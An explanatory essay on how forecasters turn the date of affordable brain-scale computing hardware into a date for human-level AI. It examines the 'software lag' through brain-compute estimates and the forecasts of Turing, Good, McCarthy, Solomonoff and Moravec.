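# The software lag in AI forecasts: from affordable brain-scale hardware to human-level AI

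## How a hardware date becomes an arrival date

Many forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI), meaning a machine that matches people across the range of intellectual work, begin with hardware. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a human brain performs, then extrapolates the falling price of computing to find the year when a machine that fast becomes affordable. Computing has been getting cheaper for some eighty years, regularly enough to give this method some basis. But the machine would also need software that nobody yet knows how to write, and there is no price trend to extrapolate for that software. The forecaster therefore still has to estimate how long after the hardware the software will arrive.

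Brain-scale hardware is a computer that performs as many operations per second as the forecaster attributes to a human brain. The hardware date is the year such a computer reaches a price the forecaster considers affordable, and the arrival date is the year the forecaster expects human-level AI. The software lag is the arrival date minus the hardware date. Some forecasters state the lag outright, but for others the reader has to calculate it.

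### The five steps

Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on when advanced AI might arrive. Having gathered the published analyses that she and her colleagues could find, Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, observed that about half of them extrapolated hardware, and she reduced these to a common recipe:

1. Estimate how much computation the brain does.
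2. Extrapolate the price of computing hardware.
3. Find the year in which brain-scale hardware becomes cheap enough.
4. Guess how long the software will take once the hardware is there.
5. Add that time to the year from step 3.

Grace thought the recipe was a reasonable start but would probably give wildly inaccurate answers. Steps 1 to 3 at least rest on things people can measure or argue about, such as neurons and chip prices, but step 4 is a guess, as she says herself.

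Written as a sum, the method is:

arrival date = hardware date + software lag

The hardware date itself comes out of four numbers and a starting year. Suppose that in year Y a dollar buys k operations per second, and that this amount doubles every d years. After t years a budget of P dollars buys P × k × 2^(t/d) operations per second. Setting that equal to the brain estimate B and solving for t gives:

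hardware date = Y + d × log₂(B / (P × k))

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. If the budget already buys more than a brain's worth of computing, the logarithm is negative and the hardware date is in the past.

### What the price and the brain estimate do to the date

The usual unit of computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number performed each second. If computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, a common reading of the historical trend, then a brain estimate ten times larger requires log₂(10), or 3.3, more doublings, which take about 5 years. Lowering the price threshold from $1 million to $1,000 requires a thousandfold more computing per dollar, which takes about 10 doublings, or 15 years.

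In a worked example two months after the first essay, Grace (2015) took a starting point of about 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar from an older price trend extended to 2015. (Her own survey of prices gave about a third of that.) The hardware dates below use the 10⁹ figure and the 18-month doubling.

| Brain estimate | Hardware date at $1 million | Hardware date at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 2010 | 2025 |
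| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2015 | 2030 |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 2020 | 2035 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 2025 | 2040 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2030 | 2045 |

A lag means very little without the price threshold used to calculate it. Suppose two people both expect human-level AI in 2030 and both credit the brain with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If one uses a threshold of $1 million, the hardware date is 2015 and the lag is 15 years. If the other uses $1,000, the hardware date is 2030 and there is no lag. They agree about brains, computers and when the AI will come, but the first seems to think software is very hard and the second seems to think it will be ready as soon as the hardware is affordable.

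Forecasters have disagreed about that threshold. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that nobody would waste a machine costing tens of millions of dollars on work that any person can do, so he set the threshold at about $1,000. Grace questioned this, since a $1,000 "brain" that works a 40-hour week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, far less than its labour would earn. She estimated that a machine that can replace a worker is worth buying at around $1 million. A low threshold gives a date by which somebody would surely have built such a machine if hardware were the only obstacle, but that date is too late to use as a central estimate.

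The doubling time matters as much, and 18 months is on the fast side for recent years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), citing the research group Epoch AI, says computing per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which means it doubles every 2.6 years. At that pace, a tenfold higher estimate of the brain's computing adds nearly 9 years instead of 5, and a fall in the hardware's price from $1 million to $1,000 takes 26 years instead of 15.

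AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) applies a compressed form of the same calculation:

T = log_R(H / C)

Here H is the computing per dollar at which hardware would match a brain at a human's cost, C is the computing a dollar bought in 2017, R is the yearly growth factor and T is the number of years until hardware reaches H. AI Impacts set the price at $2.6 million, which is $100 an hour, around the clock, for the three years a computer lasts. The other inputs had wide ranges: 10¹⁶ to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain, 0.3 billion to 30 billion FLOP/s per dollar, and growth of 1.16 to 1.78 times a year. These put the hardware date anywhere from 14 years before 2017 to 41 years after it, a range of more than half a century before any software lag is added. After also considering a still wider set of brain estimates, AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that the hardware date had already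 passed, 45% that it would fall between then and 2040, and 25% that it would come later.

### Four ways to treat the lag

Some forecasters set the lag at zero. In 1978 Moravec projected that brain-scale hardware would be cheap in ten years and that thinking machines would begin to appear then if software development "kept pace", according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. A forecaster can assume a zero lag and still think the software is hard, if they expect programmers already at work on it to finish at about the time the hardware becomes cheap.

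Other forecasters add a fixed number of years to the hardware date. In 1988, David Waltz put brain-scale hardware in 2017 and thought that human-level AI might take another twenty years, which gives 2037. If chips had improved faster and the hardware had arrived in 2007, the same lag would have given 2027. That makes sense only if most of the useful work on software has to wait for the hardware, which a lag of zero does not assume. A forecaster who thinks hardware and software progress independently should estimate a separate date for the software and use the later of the two.

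A third approach gives a probability instead of a fixed lag. In 2015, Richard Sutton gave software an even chance of following within a decade of sufficient hardware. He therefore put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2040, which implies sufficient hardware by about 2030. This reflects the uncertainty more honestly, but it is harder to check. Ten years of sufficient hardware without human-level AI would be only weak evidence against his forecast, since he gave that outcome even odds.

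The remaining treatment reduces the computation needed each year instead of adding a separate waiting period. Today's software could perhaps reach human level if it had an enormous amount of computing to run on. Better algorithms lower that amount each year, while the amount a budget buys rises. Suppose the requirement is 1,000 times what is affordable. If hardware doubles every 18 months and algorithms don't improve, the gap closes in 15 years. If the requirement also halves every three years, the gap halves every year and closes in 10.

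Forecasters who work this way often use the term effective compute for physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Part of that growth comes from investment in hardware, which rises by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so the price threshold P in the formula above rises too. Forecasters using such a model calculate the lag by comparing the model's arrival date with a separately derived hardware date, whereas in the other three treatments they choose the lag themselves.

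The lag can also be negative, because good software can make up for slow hardware, as it did in chess. If the brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and the threshold is $1,000, the table gives a hardware date of 2040, so AI that arrived in 2030 would have a lag of minus ten years. A long positive lag produces a hardware overhang, in which the hardware is more than sufficient and only the software is missing.

### How much computing a brain is worth

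Published estimates of the brain's computation run from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it takes about 80 years to grow from the lowest estimate to the highest. Much of the spread comes from how much detail forecasters think is necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, give 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for simulating a network of spiking neurons and 10²⁵ for simulating the brain's metabolism as well. Recent estimates still differ. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, give or take a factor of ten, while *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) has figures from just under 10¹⁷ to about 6 × 10¹⁸.

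A worked example from April 2015 shows how the choice of brain estimate changes a forecast. Grace held fixed the price of hardware, a tenfold improvement every four years, and a threshold at which the machine costs the same as a person earning $100 an hour. Moravec's brain estimate, scaled up from the retina, gave a hardware date of about 2009. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ gave about 2019. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for three levels of detail gave 2027, 2043 and 2055.

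The most thorough attempt to narrow the range is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after he consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith put most weight on a count of signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, connected by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He argued that the same range would probably also cover learning and computing whether each neuron fires, though he named learning as one of the largest uncertainties.

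Carlsmith also scaled up from artificial networks that classify images about as well as the visual cortex does, which gave a range of 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He then used the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information to calculate an upper limit of about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a computer running on the brain's 20 watts, though he did not consider that limit certain. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. He compares making these estimates to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The same number would be enough for a new bridge, but a better engineer might need far fewer.

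The figure of 10¹⁵ has since become something of a default. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from it to estimate the computation that the hardest tasks require, then multiplies it by ten to a hundred on the ground that the brain is unusually efficient.

A V100, a graphics chip of the time, cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so $100,000 worth of them could in theory reach Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Yet matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, if each synapse stores about a byte. That could delay a hardware date by 12 to 17 years at the 18-month doubling. Even a machine with enough hardware would lack the software, which Carlsmith warned could be extremely hard to create. He called the question of when the ability will follow the computing power "still wide open".

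### Running a model and training one

All the brain estimates above are for running compute, the operations per second needed to use a finished system. Modern machine learning systems are produced by training, which means running the system on examples over and over while adjusting its internal settings. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games against itself in training.

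A hardware date for running a human-level system can therefore fall well before the date at which anyone could afford to make one. To compare the two, a forecaster has to specify how long the computation runs. *On AI and Compute* discusses a milestone proposed by Carey, the point at which a project has as much computation as a brain performs in 18 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, this is about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 10²⁴ that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives for a human lifetime of learning. A single brain-scale computer would take 18 years to perform this computation. A laboratory that wanted the result in three months would need 72 such computers, which would delay the hardware date by about nine years for a fixed budget.

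This assumes a machine that learns as efficiently as a child. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a case in which training takes 100,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning. That would add another 25 years at the 18-month doubling time.

The compute used to run a model is not quite fixed either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can get better answers from a finished system by using more computation when they run it. The same model may therefore reach human level on an expensive machine but not on a cheap one.

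Counting the compute needed to train a model rather than run it also changes what the lag contains. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody would have known how to write by hand, so, as Carlsmith pointed out, a forecast that counts training compute starts to quantify the difficulty of the software. His colleague Ajeya Cotra built her forecast this way. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* describes its core as a probability distribution over the computation needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, where "transformative" means changing the world economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Part of what Waltz allowed twenty years for thus becomes a larger hardware requirement. Which abilities a given kind of training will produce is harder to express as a hardware requirement, and Carlsmith left that question open.

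## Programming time and missing ideas, 1950 to 1985

The earliest forecasters had no long record of computer prices to extrapolate, and they gave more thought to the software. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. That is a much easier target than human-level AI. Turing also hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", but he gave no date.

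### Turing's sixty programmers

Turing measured the hardware he needed by its storage. Estimates for the brain ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought most of that held visual impressions, so he would have been surprised if the imitation game took more than 10⁹ digits, about half the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Engineers could already build a store of 10⁷ digits, a hundredth of what he thought would be enough. Speed was probably sufficient, since the parts of a computer most like nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He expected engineers to provide the extra storage and called the problem "mainly one of programming".

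He then worked out how much programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day himself, and he reckoned that some sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

60 workers × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

This is the storage figure again, so in effect Turing assumed that people would fill the machine's entire store by hand. He had already chosen fifty years as his forecast, and he used the calculation to find how many programmers would be needed to meet it. The quantity of work is fixed at about 3,000 years of one person's labour, so 600 programmers would need five years and six would need 500. If software consists of a fixed quantity of work like this, anyone with enough money can shorten the software lag, perhaps to zero, by hiring more programmers.

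Turing's estimate assumes that the design already exists and only the writing remains. It also assumes that sixty people can divide the work without getting in each other's way and, as Turing himself specified, that nothing goes into the wastepaper basket. He doesn't seem to have meant the estimate as a plan, since he immediately added that a quicker method seemed desirable.

Turing proposed programming the mind of a child and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. If so, the program could be short, and teaching would fill most of the machine's memory. He assumed that the teaching would take about as much work as raising a human child.

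Nobody knew what the short program should be. Turing expected to find it by teaching one child machine, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He compared this to evolution but thought it would go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it. He thought rewards and punishments carried too little information to be enough, so the machine would also have to take instruction in some kind of language. He had taught a few things to one simple child machine, but he considered his teaching methods too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

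The child machine makes the lag much harder to estimate. The lag depends on how many machines the experimenters have to try and how long they must teach each one before they can judge it, and Turing gave neither number. If each machine took twenty years, trying three one after another would take longer than he forecast. Experimenters could abandon an unpromising machine early or teach several at once. But extra programmers would no longer shorten the work in proportion, and neither would a faster computer if a human teacher limited the speed of teaching.

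### Good's networks

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, also wanted to teach a machine as one teaches a child, but he tied his forecasts more closely to hardware. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed 1978. He suspected that programming techniques might not be enough and that engineers might have to build networks resembling those in the brain, then train them by demonstration and reward. He thought the main problem was making a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and one with the baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that. On this view, progress beyond the lizard was mostly a matter of paying for a bigger machine. He based his cost estimate on the cortex's 10¹⁰ neurons and their connections.

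*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) set a higher target: a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good thought it would cost only about twice as much as a machine of ordinary intellect. To design one, he wrote, "we need to understand more about the human brain or human thought or both". This seems to imply a wait for a theory, separate from any wait for hardware, but he didn't estimate how long it would last. He expected an artificial neural network to learn the meanings of words largely by itself, provided that its designers chose the right parameters and connected it properly to its senses and limbs. They would find those parameters by successive approximation.

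At $10 for each artificial neuron, Good put the cost of simulating a whole brain at about $100 billion. He doubted that anyone would provide more than £100 million, or one "millikeynes", a thousandth of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world by one estimate. That was $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, so the price had to fall about 360-fold. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls a chart he drew in 1974 on which the cost of a transistor fell a hundredfold every decade. If $10 was a fair price in 1964, when Good finished revising his text, and artificial neurons had become cheaper at that rate, the machine would have become affordable in about 1977.

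Good's own expectations for the hardware were similar. He foresaw great advances in miniaturisation by 1980, and thought that the achievements of people working closely with computers would by then be attracting large grants. *Technological Singularity* quotes a passage in which he considered it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. The roughly twenty years between the hardware and the end of the century can't be read as an allowance for software, because he was naming a date by which the machine would probably exist, and it might have come well before then.

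*Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of which had yet to arrive. AI Impacts gives Good's forecast as 1993, plus or minus a decade, and reports that he based it on the number of neurons in the brain and on one of two developments: electronic components that were cheap, fast and well organised enough, or a good understanding of the nature of language. If the components are enough, the machine arrives with them and the software lag is zero. The price of components may hardly affect the date if the machine depends instead on understanding language. Neither route adds further years for software, though "well organised" includes some of the software, since somebody has to work out the organisation.

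In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good's date moved back by fifteen.

### McCarthy's missing ideas

John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that is usually considered the start of AI research, believed for decades that the hardware was already adequate. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". Moravec, his student in the early 1970s, remembers him arguing in many essays that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec disagreed because he had found the laboratory's mainframe far too slow even for simple vision.

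McCarthy's hardware date is therefore 1977 at the latest, but it doesn't help predict when human-level AI will arrive. He wrote that most AI researchers believed human-level AI required new fundamental ideas, and that nobody could therefore predict when it would come. By 2007, the lag on his account was already thirty years, with no indication of whether it was nearly over.

He argued that a program can do only what its designers understand well enough to put into it. When a computer needed a great deal of computation to match people at a task, he took this as proof that its designers had not understood how to do the task efficiently. The chess computer Deep Blue made up for this lack of understanding by using many millions of times as much computation as a human player. He expected people who understood chess thinking better to write programs that played at human level with far less computation.

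This is a very strong claim about efficiency. Moravec puts the computers available to AI researchers in the 1970s at about 1 MIPS, or a million instructions per second. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second, a billion times more. McCarthy was supposing that a good enough program could do a person's intellectual work with roughly a billionth of the brain's computation. Nobody had yet written the efficient chess program he offered as an example.

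McCarthy did not think the missing ideas had to be complicated. In a recorded talk, *AI will be simple*, he imagines that AI takes 200 years and that someone then writes a textbook about it. He says the hardest part to write will be explaining why people hadn't thought of it 200 years earlier. He points out that Leibniz invented binary numbers but not propositional calculus, the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not", which George Boole developed 150 years later. If simple ideas can take that long to find, more money or faster chips won't reliably speed up the search.

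### Solomonoff's two stages

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from examples, agreed that a theory was missing but was willing to estimate when it would arrive. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) wanted a general theory of problem solving that would explain how a machine can learn, form and test new concepts, and store information usefully. He thought it could take 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. Too few people were working on it. Companies had begun making money from expert systems, programs built from a specialist's knowledge of one field, and this drew bright graduate students away from theory.

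He thought five or ten years might be enough, once the theory existed, to produce a machine that could usefully work on improving itself and another that could read almost any English text. Like Turing, he doubted that people could program all this by hand. The meaning of a word depends too much on its context, so the machine would have to learn English much as a child does. A machine with nearly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics, science and industry would follow in "only a few years more". AI Impacts rounds the whole period after the theory to ten or fifteen years.

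Together, the two stages give an arrival date between 1996 and 2050, or between 1997 and 2025 using the more likely range for the theory. Only five years of the spread come from the engineering, and the rest comes from the theory that precedes it.

Solomonoff adds these ten or fifteen years to the date of the theory, whereas other forecasters add similar allowances to a hardware date. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price halved every four years. At that rate, the price would reach $1 million in 1998. Measured from that date, his forecast of 1996 to 2050 implies a software lag of between minus 2 and plus 52 years. If the price had halved every two years, it would have reached $1 million in about 1992, but his forecast would have been the same. A ten-year delay to the theory would move both ends of the forecast by ten years.

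In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff said that his $10 million figure might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. At his rate of improvement, the hardware would then reach any given price 6 to 13 years later, but he did not change his date for the near-human machine. He believed that a machine needed at least the brain's computing capacity, but he expected that somebody could pay for one such machine by the time anybody knew how to use it.

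Hardware prices affect his dates only after that, when he considers how soon machines could match the whole community of computer scientists. Ten thousand brain-scale machines would have cost $100 billion in 1985, and he expected them to cost $100 million forty years later. Artificial computer scientists would then make hardware improve faster, so the same money would buy more of them. With $10 million a year to spend, his equations reach infinity in about 11 years. He took this to mean that the equations break down, though he still thought a hundredfold growth very likely.

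### What would have proved each view wrong

Turing proposed to test his forecast by waiting until the end of the century and playing the imitation game. A failure would count against his date but hardly against his estimate of the labour, because nobody had a design for sixty people to write out. To refute that estimate, a team would have to either lose with a program that followed a complete design and filled the store, or win with one far shorter than 10⁹ digits. His child-machine proposal is harder to refute, because if one machine learns badly, the experimenter can always blame the choice of machine and try another.

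Good's 1970 forecast for an ultraintelligent machine ran to 2003, and none had been built by then, so his date was wrong. It is less clear whether he was also wrong about hardware. A defender could say that the components had become cheap and fast but nobody had organised them well enough. That defence is fair, but it concedes that the forecast should have allowed separate time for organising them.

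McCarthy gave no date, so no delay could count against him. A human-level program running on a 1977 computer would prove him right, but nobody knows how to show that such a program is impossible. Human-level AI on enormous modern machines would not refute his opinion that 1977 computers were fast enough, because he would attribute the extra computation to poor understanding. It could still be evidence against the need for new ideas if its builders had only scaled up methods already familiar in the 1970s.

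Solomonoff's forecast could be wrong in more ways. A general theory of intelligence might not appear by 2035, or it might appear and not lead to a near-human machine within fifteen years. Somebody might also build the machine without a general theory, in which case the theory was never the bottleneck he took it for. He partly allowed for this, since he thought a large collection of expert systems on a very fast computer might produce something superficially similar. The fifteen-year prediction is hard to test because researchers may never agree on the year in which they acquired a general theory, whereas anyone can look up when a price threshold was reached. In 1985, Solomonoff listed several promising attempts at such a theory, including his own.

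## Moravec's claim that software keeps pace with hardware, 1976 to 2009

Moravec, who thought McCarthy far too optimistic about existing computers, was writing a program at Stanford to steer a vehicle by television camera. The program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often had to run tens of pictures to tell whether a change had helped, which took hours. He could not try other changes that he thought would help, because they would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower. He concluded that slow hardware was holding the software back, and he expected faster machines to lead to better programs.

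### The 1976 essay

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), Moravec estimated that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too slow. One of the two methods he used to reach this figure was to compare the PDP-10, the standard laboratory machine, with human vision. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one simple filter to an image of a million points. He estimated that human vision performs 10,000 such operations a second, which would require 1.6 million PDP-10s. He reduced this to about 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

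For the other estimate, Moravec treated each neuron as a switch that can change a thousand times a second. Forty billion neurons could then generate 40 trillion bits a second, compared with 8.5 million for the PDP-10. He called this a ratio of about a million, though the ratio of his figures is nearly five million.

A small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 if bought in quantity, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected a hundredfold fall in the next five years, as cheap processors found a mass market, and the usual tenfold fall in the five years after that. This would bring the price of the million computers down to $1 million in ten years, between 1986 and 1988, instead of the fifteen years it would have taken at the usual rate.

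Moravec supposed that thinking machines would begin to appear at the same time if software kept pace. He thought keeping pace would become easier because big computers are "great programming aids". He believed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the computing power to run them. He expected that faster machines would let researchers compare these methods by experiment, and that the first clumsy systems would help write better ones.

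Moravec compared this to the history of flight. Designers with a powerful engine can get a crude aircraft off the ground and improve the wings afterwards. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. The comparison assumes that a very fast computer running a crude program would also show some intelligence for its designers to improve, but with the wrong program it may show none.

The forecast failed before anyone could test that assumption. In the mid-1980s a workstation about as fast as a PDP-10 still cost around $10,000, so a million of them would have cost $10 billion, ten thousand times what Moravec had allowed for.

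Moravec explained in 2004 how his expectations had changed. In 1974 he had imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, which would connect a million chips within ten years for a few billion dollars. Researchers would develop the algorithms on the computer as it grew. By the end of the 1970s he could see that nobody would pay for this, but he thought an effort like that of the weapons laboratories could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, and he began to wait for machines that cost $10,000 or less. He put the hardware date back each time because he expected less money for AI, and he did not mention programming proving harder than he had expected.

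### What *Mind Children* forecast

Later writers disagree about when *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) predicted human-level AI would arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of forecasts based on the brain's computing power, has taken the date to be about 2010. Other readers have taken it to be 2028.

The book's mention of 2010 is about hardware. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second. He wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030.

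The 2028 date comes from the same calculation, which Moravec (1989) sets out more fully in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book. A typical desk computer was about a million times too weak to match a brain. Computing per dollar had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so a millionfold improvement would take forty. He then asked "what about the software?" and discussed it separately. A summary of the book says only that he expected "human equivalence" in machines within forty years, which is easy to mistake for a forecast of the finished AI.

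He also forecast the AI, but less precisely. Kirkus Reviews quotes the book's opening, in which he expects robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by 2038. In *After Life* he expected the AI industry to be selling "superb intellectual capabilities" by about 2030. Engineers would then have to join these to robots that could already see, move and imagine the results of their actions, which he thought might take many years.

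Moravec forecast only a sufficiently powerful supercomputer for 2010. He forecast cheap hardware and excellent reasoning programs for about 2030, and humanlike robots becoming common by 2038. His dates imply a software lag of up to eight years if the price threshold for hardware is $1,000, but more than twenty years if it is $10 million.

His 2004 account gives the book's hardware forecast as a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, which fits the book well enough. If the price of computing falls a thousandfold every twenty years, it falls tenfold in about seven, so a machine that costs $1,000 in 2030 would have cost $10,000 in about 2023.

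### The retina calculation

Moravec submitted a new version of the argument to a journal in December 1997. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started from the retina because biologists understood it well and programmers had already written software that did a similar job for robots.

1. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement at one point in an image.
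2. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each reporting on its own patch of the image. A million detections take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The last step is the most doubtful. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. In the 1980s Moravec had used a compromise factor of 10,000. Switching to volume raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain tenfold.

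Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote *Whole Brain Emulation*, objected to this step in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He preferred to count neurons, which he said would make the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina, and he concluded that Moravec's total might be 10 to 100 times too small. But this multiplier is smaller than Moravec's, so it gives a smaller total, 1 million to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg's other estimate, based on the signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex, was higher than Moravec's, at 10 billion MIPS. The lowest and highest of these figures are 13 doublings apart, or about 20 years at 18 months per doubling.

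Moravec replied that two small neurons can evolve as easily as one twice the size, so volume should be the better guide to computing power. He admitted that the retina might be unrepresentative. Because vision matters so much and the retina has to be so thin, it may have evolved to do more computation than the same volume of ordinary brain tissue, which would make his total too high. But better designs might also have evolved where the tissue did not have to be transparent, which would make his total too low.

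Moravec's hardware estimate of 100 million MIPS also depends on how efficient the software is. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows 1,000 instructions per second for each, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. The estimate was for "very efficient programs" that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. If the first human-level program were ten times less efficient, it would need ten times the hardware, which would arrive three to seven years later, depending on how fast computing power doubles. Moravec found some support for his estimate in the chess computer Deep Blue, which had beaten the world champion with about a thirtieth of 100 million MIPS.

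A personal computer in 1997 performed about 100 MIPS, so the gap was again a millionfold, or 20 doublings. Moravec reported that the doubling time had shortened from two years to 18 months in the 1980s and to about one year in the late 1990s. Twenty doublings from 1997 would take until 2017 at one year each, 2027 at 18 months, or 2037 at two years. He expected familiar manufacturing methods to produce chips of over 100,000 MIPS in about a decade. For the remaining factor of a thousand, he relied partly on components that so far worked only in laboratories, and he expected 100 million MIPS to reach home computers "before 2030". His estimate of the brain's computing power had risen tenfold since *Mind Children*, but the faster doubling offset the increase, so his forecast date hardly changed.

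### The evidence that AI keeps pace with computers

Moravec claimed that AI tends to improve at the same pace as the hardware its researchers can use. If that holds all the way to human level, the software lag should be close to zero. His main evidence was a series of robot vision tasks and the computing power each one needed.

| Power | What a robot vision program could do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or a white spot |
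| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as smart bombs did |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Form a rough three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The bottom row was a projection from existing programs, which needed about an hour to find an object at 10 MIPS. At 10,000 MIPS the same computation would take less than four seconds. Moravec therefore had at least one real case in which the software existed before the hardware that would make it useful.

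But the list contains only tasks that somebody had already programmed, at least in a slow form. It is good evidence that these tasks needed a certain amount of computing power, but not that power alone will produce a program for a task that nobody knows how to program. Researchers also gained experience and tried new methods while computers improved, and the list does not separate the effects of these changes.

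In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that expert systems, neural networks, fuzzy logic and other fashions of the 1980s had each produced simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems. The vision and speech programs that worked relatively well used a mixture of statistics, geometry and other mathematics, and ran effectively on conventional computers. Two groups with equally fast machines could therefore get very different results, depending on their methods.

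Włodzisław Duch, another of the commentators, called speed "just one necessary condition". He wrote that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised machines that would make enormous numbers of logical inferences per second, but had achieved little. Researchers still did not know how to represent complex knowledge or common sense. Moravec answered by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only 1,000 times smaller than a person's, whereas he estimated that computers had been a hundred million times too weak. This is a good argument that a very small brain isn't enough, but Duch had already agreed that speed was necessary and doubted only whether it was sufficient.

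### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Many of Moravec's colleagues thought human-level AI was centuries away, because fifty years of research had barely produced the mentality of an insect. He replied that for thirty of those years researchers had used the same amount of computing power. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS.

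Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a preview of a chapter from his next book, attributed this to funding. AI researchers of the mid-1960s had access to machines costing $10 million. Their successors used $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in that decade. Budgets fell about as fast as prices, and the number of researchers sharing the field's money grew. From 1990 the power available to each program began to double every year, and it reached 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years machines began to read text and recognise speech, and robots began to drive across country.

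If this history is right, the decades of slow progress are weak evidence about how long software takes once the hardware is good enough, because the hardware was never good enough during that time. This removes a reason to expect a long lag, but it isn't evidence for a short one. A researcher who thought AI needed both faster machines and fifty years of new ideas would also have expected slow progress.

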